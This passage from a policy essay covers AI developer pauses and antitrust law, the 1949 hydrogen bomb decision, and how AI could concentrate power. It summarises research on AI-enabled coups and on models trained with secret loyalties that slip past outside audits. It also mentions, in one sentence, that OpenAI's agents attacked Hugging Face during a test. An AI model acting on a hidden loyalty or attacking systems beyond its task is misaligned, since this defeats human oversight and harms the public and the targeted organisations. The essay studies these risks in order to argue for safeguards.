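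Sacks is right that each company can legally slow down by itself. Two companies can do so at the same time if they haven't agreed to. But he also wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", and the law may forbid such an agreement. His advice works best if OpenAI and Anthropic are far ahead of everyone else, as he believes, and each expects the other to slow down without a promise. Otherwise the more cautious company gets the worst result in the worked example.

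Officials were nearly as unreceptive. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would keep out new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law was sufficient but offered to meet with any worried laboratory. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that their predecessors in the Biden administration, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also saw no need for an exemption. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and smaller technology companies feared an exemption would strengthen the largest developers.

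Their suspicion has some basis. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption that companies sought from Congress and regulators as broad, whereas Amodei called his waiver narrow. Even a narrow waiver would cover the pace of development, on which these companies compete most directly. To reduce the risk of abuse, a waiver could require that officials attend the discussions and that any agreement be published, and it could expire automatically after a year or so.

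The officials' alternatives cover only part of what a pause needs. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, and a similar statement could cover dangerous behaviour in AI models. According to Mondaq, such a statement would not necessarily cover release dates or the speed of development. Existing law on joint research offers only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Lent and Schwartz (2026) report in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* that the department relaunched this service on 8 July and four weeks later withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987. Such letters also do not stop states or customers from suing.

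Within a week of Amodei's essay, on 18 September, four consumers brought a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that he knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had confirmed that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

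Companies can publicly endorse the same idea without agreeing to limit output, and these companies' continued releases will help their defence. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs, though companies can work on safety without promising anything about speed. Whatever the outcome, the case gives every company a reason to say less to its rivals, which makes trust harder to build.

Congress could remove the antitrust obstacle. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in 2026, but according to the September complaint, Congress has enacted none. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts whether one was necessary (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). A law requiring every frontier developer to wait between models would be a cleaner solution, because companies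 that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. Antitrust law therefore helps to explain why companies have not arranged a pause themselves, but not why the government has not ordered one.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

American leaders faced a comparable choice in 1949. In August the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, years before many in Washington had expected. Some physicists and officials then called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs dropped on Japan.

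The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the weapons programme, consulted its scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer. All eight who met in late October opposed a crash programme. Six wrote that the United States should never build the bomb, which might become "a weapon of genocide", and hoped its restraint would set an example. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, also condemned the weapon on moral grounds, but proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a foreign test without inspectors, and that its atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

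The majority of the General Advisory Committee would have paused work on the hydrogen bomb whatever Moscow did, while Fermi and Rabi sought a mutual pause that each side could check. On the Atomic Energy Commission, Chairman David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed the programme, and Lewis Strauss and Gordon Dean supported it.

None of them could veto the bomb, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff and influential members of Congress wanted. The decision belonged to President Truman. On 31 January 1950 he met Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence for a few minutes. By later accounts he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said that the United States had no choice. He announced the same day that work would continue. Truman reasoned as though racing were the better choice whatever Moscow did, and he never tried the pledge.

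The pledge might well have failed. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or weakness and kept working. Soviet scientists had begun work on the weapon before Truman decided to pursue it. Probably at most one of the two governments was willing to pause, and a mutual pause needed both.

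Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have safely delayed its hydrogen bomb. It tested a full hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union did not test a comparable bomb until November 1955. If the Americans had held back and the Soviets had kept to that schedule, York thought, the United States could have caught up soon afterwards. Meanwhile it would have had a large stock of atomic bombs, including some that yielded about 500 kilotons. On his account, Truman could have tried for an agreement with little risk to American security. Truman, however, had to decide without York's knowledge of how the race turned out.

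The decision supports the view that opposition among experts achieves little unless the person with the final say shares it. York's conclusion is harder to apply to AI. Other countries can detect the radioactive debris from a hydrogen bomb test, but an AI training run leaves no such trace. In 1950 the government owned the whole programme and could stop it with an order, whereas an AI pause would require several companies with shareholders and customers to stop. Pausing AI could also delay new medicines, which was not a concern with the bomb.

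AI differs most from the hydrogen bomb in what happens to a country that falls behind. Hydrogen bombs did not help design better ones, and the country without them could still threaten terrible retaliation. If AI speeds up its own development, a rival's lead of a few months could grow during a pause, and nobody knows whether existing weapons would deter a state with superintelligence. The bomb was also harmless until somebody chose to use it, but an AI developer can cause damage before any leader has decided to use the system, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

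## Which path concentrates power most?

The choice between racing, slowing down and stopping also affects who controls the strongest AI and how many other people could stop them from abusing it. Rulers and owners have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. AI may do enough of the work of these people to weaken that check, whichever country or company is ahead.

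### Why refusal has protected people

In August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but legislators got inside and voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon four months later, found that the legislators were able to vote partly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

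Suppose a plot needs n people, and each has a probability r of refusing to take part or exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody stops the plot is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If each person has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.6% for a plot that needs 100 people. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance rises to 77%. The advantage of a small plot is probably smaller than this, because real plotters choose people they trust, and people who see others obey are more likely to obey. An AI system could also refuse, but copies of one model would tend to decide alike, so a thousand of them might offer only one chance of refusal.

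Workers have a similar hold over the people who need their labour and taxes. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil, because a government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its citizens' work and has less reason to educate or listen to them. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, so the effect is not inevitable, but the country already had strong institutions.

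Amodei also worries that drone armies would remove the people who could refuse orders. In June 2026 he proposed that autonomous weapons be subject to courts and legislation as well as to commanders.

The idea that AI could free rulers from needing other people's cooperation is still mostly a forecast. AI cannot guard a prison, and a ruler who relied on it would still need chip suppliers, power companies and data centre staff. But AI has already made human cooperation less necessary for computer work such as reading intercepted messages or searching networks for flaws.

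### Three routes to a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe how a small group could use AI to seize power illegally, even in an established democracy. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with a rival army. Somebody then has to decide whom the new systems obey, and the simplest choice is the person at the top. Once AI fills enough posts, that person can give orders that human staff would have refused or leaked. Automating the whole army would not be necessary, because a few battalions have been enough for some past coups when other units were afraid to intervene. Hegseth's instruction to treat delay as more dangerous than imperfect alignment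 adds to the pressure to automate quickly, though it is not evidence that he wants to misuse the systems.

Another route relies on hidden loyalties. An executive, a rogue employee or a foreign spy might train a model to serve them while it behaved normally for everyone else. If a government then used the model widely, that person would have copies of it secretly working for them throughout the state. A model that helped build its successors might pass the loyalty on. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models deliberately built this way and found that outside audits detected little, while checks on the training data worked much better. This is a good reason to give embedded evaluators access to training data, and to worry about any company that withholds it.

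Exclusive access to a very capable model could be enough to concentrate power, even if the model isn't disloyal. A few people might use it for planning, hacking and weapons research that once took thousands of experts. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which only a company executive and a few trusted researchers can use the next model, without restrictions. Companies already use models internally before release. When a company withholds a dangerous model, it protects the public from criminals but widens the gap between itself and everyone else. Anthropic narrowed that gap by sharing Mythos with partners, although it chose them itself.

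The gap could also grow without any plot. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that when growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even if everyone follows the same path. In one simple case, the growth rate rises in proportion to size:

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − k·x₀·t)

Here x₀ is a group's starting size, t is time and k is a constant that sets how fast it grows. Suppose group A starts 10% ahead of group B. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, A would stay 10% ahead. Under the formula, A is 83% ahead when B has grown fivefold, and 11 times as large as B when B has grown tenfold. The formula cannot hold for long, since it soon predicts infinite size. Shortages of chips and electricity would slow the leader, and rivals would copy what they could.

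### Safeguards and objections

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. Developers would also look for hidden loyalties, monitor how staff use large amounts of computing power, and share their strongest capabilities with several groups so that none has them alone. Governments would write these duties into laws and contracts. Armed forces would buy AI from several suppliers so that no one person could control most of it.

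A model that refused only unlawful orders would be compatible with the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use". But it is hard to decide what is lawful in the middle of a crisis. A model that deferred to the president's lawyers would give little protection against the president, and one that judged for itself might refuse a legitimate order. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic also gives suppliers a commercial reason to avoid any refusals.

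Critics of the coup scenario can object that a plotter needs AI that follows orders. If developers cannot reliably control their models, neither can a general or a chief executive, who might end up handing power to the AI. That risk should deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one would be more dangerous, because a coup carried out by AI would remove the people best placed to stop the AI if it misbehaved.

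A more practical objection is that no company or government is far enough ahead of its rivals to carry out a coup. The leading American developers are a few months apart, so opponents of a coup would have comparable systems. This parity is probably the best protection available today, and it would weaken if recursive self-improvement let one developer pull away.

The safeguards can also conflict with security, since each additional group with access to a dangerous model gives thieves another chance to steal it. Giving Congress and the courts their own access through a small, vetted staff would end the monopoly without adding many users.

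### How to test a charge of regulatory capture

A few companies could also gain control legally, through rules that keep competitors out. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he compared the proposed stockbroker-style regulator to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, calling it a "DMV for AI". In the September post that Townhall reprinted, he said METR was not independent because it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

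Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, is more worried about restrictions on open models. The Decoder reports that he accuses Anthropic of exaggerating risks to win rules that would mainly hurt those models. According to the broadcaster TVW, he said "Capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger" because AI will "mediate all of our information diet". Some supporters of regulation share his suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for rejecting rules but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them.

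The political scientist Daniel Carpenter set a demanding standard for accusations of regulatory capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). An accuser should say what the public interest requires, show that policy shifted from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended and worked for the shift. For AI, useful evidence includes who drafts the rules, how much compliance costs, which firms are exempt and who chooses the auditors.

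The drafting of the October bill counts against Anthropic, which confirmed that the bill was its own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, Mother Jones reports. Charlie Bullock noted that the draft gave officials almost no power to write further rules, whereas the FRONTIER Act gave them a great deal (thezvi). Without that power, a regulator could not easily tighten the requirements as models improved.

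Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft was a basis for discussion and did not contain everything the company wanted. He promised to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. This is a real concession, but he made it after the draft leaked.

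The exemptions for smaller developers count in Anthropic's favour. Its June framework would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June also sets its threshold at $500 million in revenue. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies the draft would cover.

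Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) warns that Anthropic would clear a size threshold and startups would not. In these two proposals, duties begin at the threshold, so a startup below it would owe nothing. The column's argument about cost is better, since a large company can absorb the price of an audit more easily than a smaller one. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of revenue at a company that earned $500 million and 0.05% at one that earned $40 billion. But for a newcomer that spent $1 billion a year on research, compliance would add 2% to that spending, which would hardly be the main barrier to entry.

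Delay could protect the leading companies more than audits do. If Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait applied to every model that was much better than its developer's previous one, companies trying to catch up would also have to wait, and the ranking might not change. If it applied only to models ahead of the whole industry, others could catch up while the leader waited. Anthropic's 14-day trial covers models that advance the frontier, which is the less self-serving version. Lawmakers should specify which models a wait would cover.

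LeCun's concern about open models is also harder to dismiss than the complaint about startups. Nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it, so a regulator would have good reason to demand more from open developers before release, even if it did not intend to harm them.

Under the Obernolte and Trahan draft, companies would hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that picks its own auditor can still choose a lenient one. The Townhall column adds that two early investors in Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, are also major funders of AI safety groups. This conflict of interest is worth managing, but it does not show that any evaluator has softened a finding. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning the auditors itself.

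On this evidence, Anthropic's proposals would do little to drive out small competitors. The October draft looks more like a different kind of capture, since it would have shielded the largest developers from states and most federal agencies. A company could seek regulation for two reasons at once. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes Axios' view that the companies do not trust themselves or each other in an unregulated race, then suggests that they may want to entrench their position.

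Opponents of regulation should face the same test. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), written for Andreessen Horowitz, argues that without startups, rich incumbents would control the market. The firm invests in startups, and its founders are major donors to Leading the Future. The proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, which offered no federal safety rules in return, would have helped investors like them at least as much as Anthropic's draft would have helped Anthropic.

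### AI companies as a tier of risk

Amodei has named his own industry as a possible abuser of AI. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he listed AI companies fourth among the actors he worried about, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and other undemocratic countries with large data centres. "It is somewhat awkward to say this as the CEO of an AI company," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He pointed out that companies control the data centres, know the most about the models and could manipulate their huge numbers of users.

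He ranked companies below governments mainly because they lack a state's legitimacy and institutions. He suggested that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. Companies could easily make such promises, but outsiders would struggle to check them without access to company records. He also ranked the groups separately, although a company with the best model and a government with an army would be most dangerous if they worked together.

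### Six arrangements compared

The table shows who would hold power under the main options. A real policy could combine several of them.

| Arrangement | Who controls the strongest models | Who can check them | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open racing | Individual companies, led by OpenAI and Anthropic | Rivals, customers, and courts after harm occurs | Sacks called the two leaders a duopoly, but other developers remain within months of them |
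| Pacing agreed among incumbents | The same companies, under a shared speed limit | Evaluators whom the companies admit | Evaluators have less access than the companies promised; consumers have sued |
| Release control by executive directive | Companies build them, and officials decide who may use them | Courts, if a company sues; Congress, through hearings | The White House restricted Mythos in the spring and two Anthropic models in June |
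| Statutory regime with an independent agency | Companies, under published rules | The agency, licensed auditors, courts and Congress | Congress has not created one |
| Single national project | The president, a few officials and their contractors | Congress and internal watchdogs, if they know enough | No public US project exists; Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude |
| Ban | Nobody may build above the limit; companies keep permitted models | Courts and Congress check the enforcers; a treaty could add foreign inspectors | The Sanders and Casar bill stayed in committee |

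A single national project would concentrate power most. It would bring the best models, the leading researchers and the armed forces under one chain of command, and secrecy would keep most outsiders from judging it. During the Manhattan Project, Vice President Harry Truman learned the details of the atomic bomb only after he became president. An elected government has a better claim to such power than a company does, and one project would end the race between American laboratories. But that project would also remove the rivals who could expose or resist abuse.

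Controlling releases by directive comes next, because one official can decide which company prospers and who gets the strongest tools. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials feared that the model would reach the wrong people, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both new customers and the government. They had no specific authority to block the model and no stated threshold for doing so. Anthropic could have refused, but that would have further damaged its relations with the administration. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

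An agreement among incumbents would leave several companies in control of the models, but give them less reason to criticise one another. Its effect on concentration would depend partly on which developers it covered. Smaller developers could catch up if only OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, but an agreement that also covered the smaller developers could preserve the leaders' advantage. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times accusing Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies". Lawyers have begun to advise on such pacts (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*), but keeping a pact legal does not make it accountable to the public.

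Open racing is the hardest path to rank because its effect may change over time. It disperses power while several developers have similar capabilities, but if AI research accelerates as the growth formula implies, it could produce a single winner that nobody could check.

A statutory regime offers more checks than the other arrangements that let development continue, since a company could appeal against a decision and outsiders could read the rules. But the main bills of 2026 would not have made the regulator independent. The FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft, and the Obernolte and Trahan draft all relied on the Commerce Department, which answers to the president. The Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei uses as a model for an AI regulator, also answers to the president, as part of the Transportation Department. Even a separate agency might not stay independent, because in March 2025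 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission despite a law that allowed removal only for specified causes. A new agency would need fixed terms, secure funding and courts willing to defend both.

If every government obeyed a ban, it would concentrate AI capability least, because nobody would have the most powerful systems. It would still give the state broad powers to inspect and punish. If the ban exempted the armed forces, or if a government broke it in secret, the result would resemble a national project with even less competition.

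### Do divided elites protect the public?

James Madison wrote in 1788 that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", and several events of 2026 support him. Anthropic's refusal made the Pentagon's demands public, employees of rival companies backed Anthropic in court, and a judge blocked one of Hegseth's two labels. After Anthropic's draft bill reached Politico, policy specialists quickly found its weaknesses and the company promised changes. A united industry would probably have faced less scrutiny.

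But rivals do not always block an abuse. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI was ready to take its place. The companies can also act together when their interests align, as they did over the White House Accord.

Division is most dangerous when anyone can act alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg show why. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous kind of model to be safe. If any of them can go ahead, the chance that at least one does is

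1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If all five had to agree, the chance would be 0.001%. But the same rule could block useful models. If each developer had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model, at least one would veto it 41% of the time. Extra vetoes are therefore most valuable for actions that would be hard to reverse.

Whoever acts first can also shape what everyone else does. Naunihal Singh found in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup tend to join the side they expect to win, so plotters who look victorious early may need few troops. Lutnick's June letter worked in a loosely similar way, since Anthropic had to comply before anyone could challenge it, although an administration has much stronger institutions than an army in the middle of a coup.

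South Korea's divided leaders protected the public in 2024 because the constitution gave them a quick way to act on their disagreement. A majority of the National Assembly could order the president to end martial law, and 190 members voted to do so within hours. Nobody outside the US executive branch could overturn Lutnick's letter as quickly.
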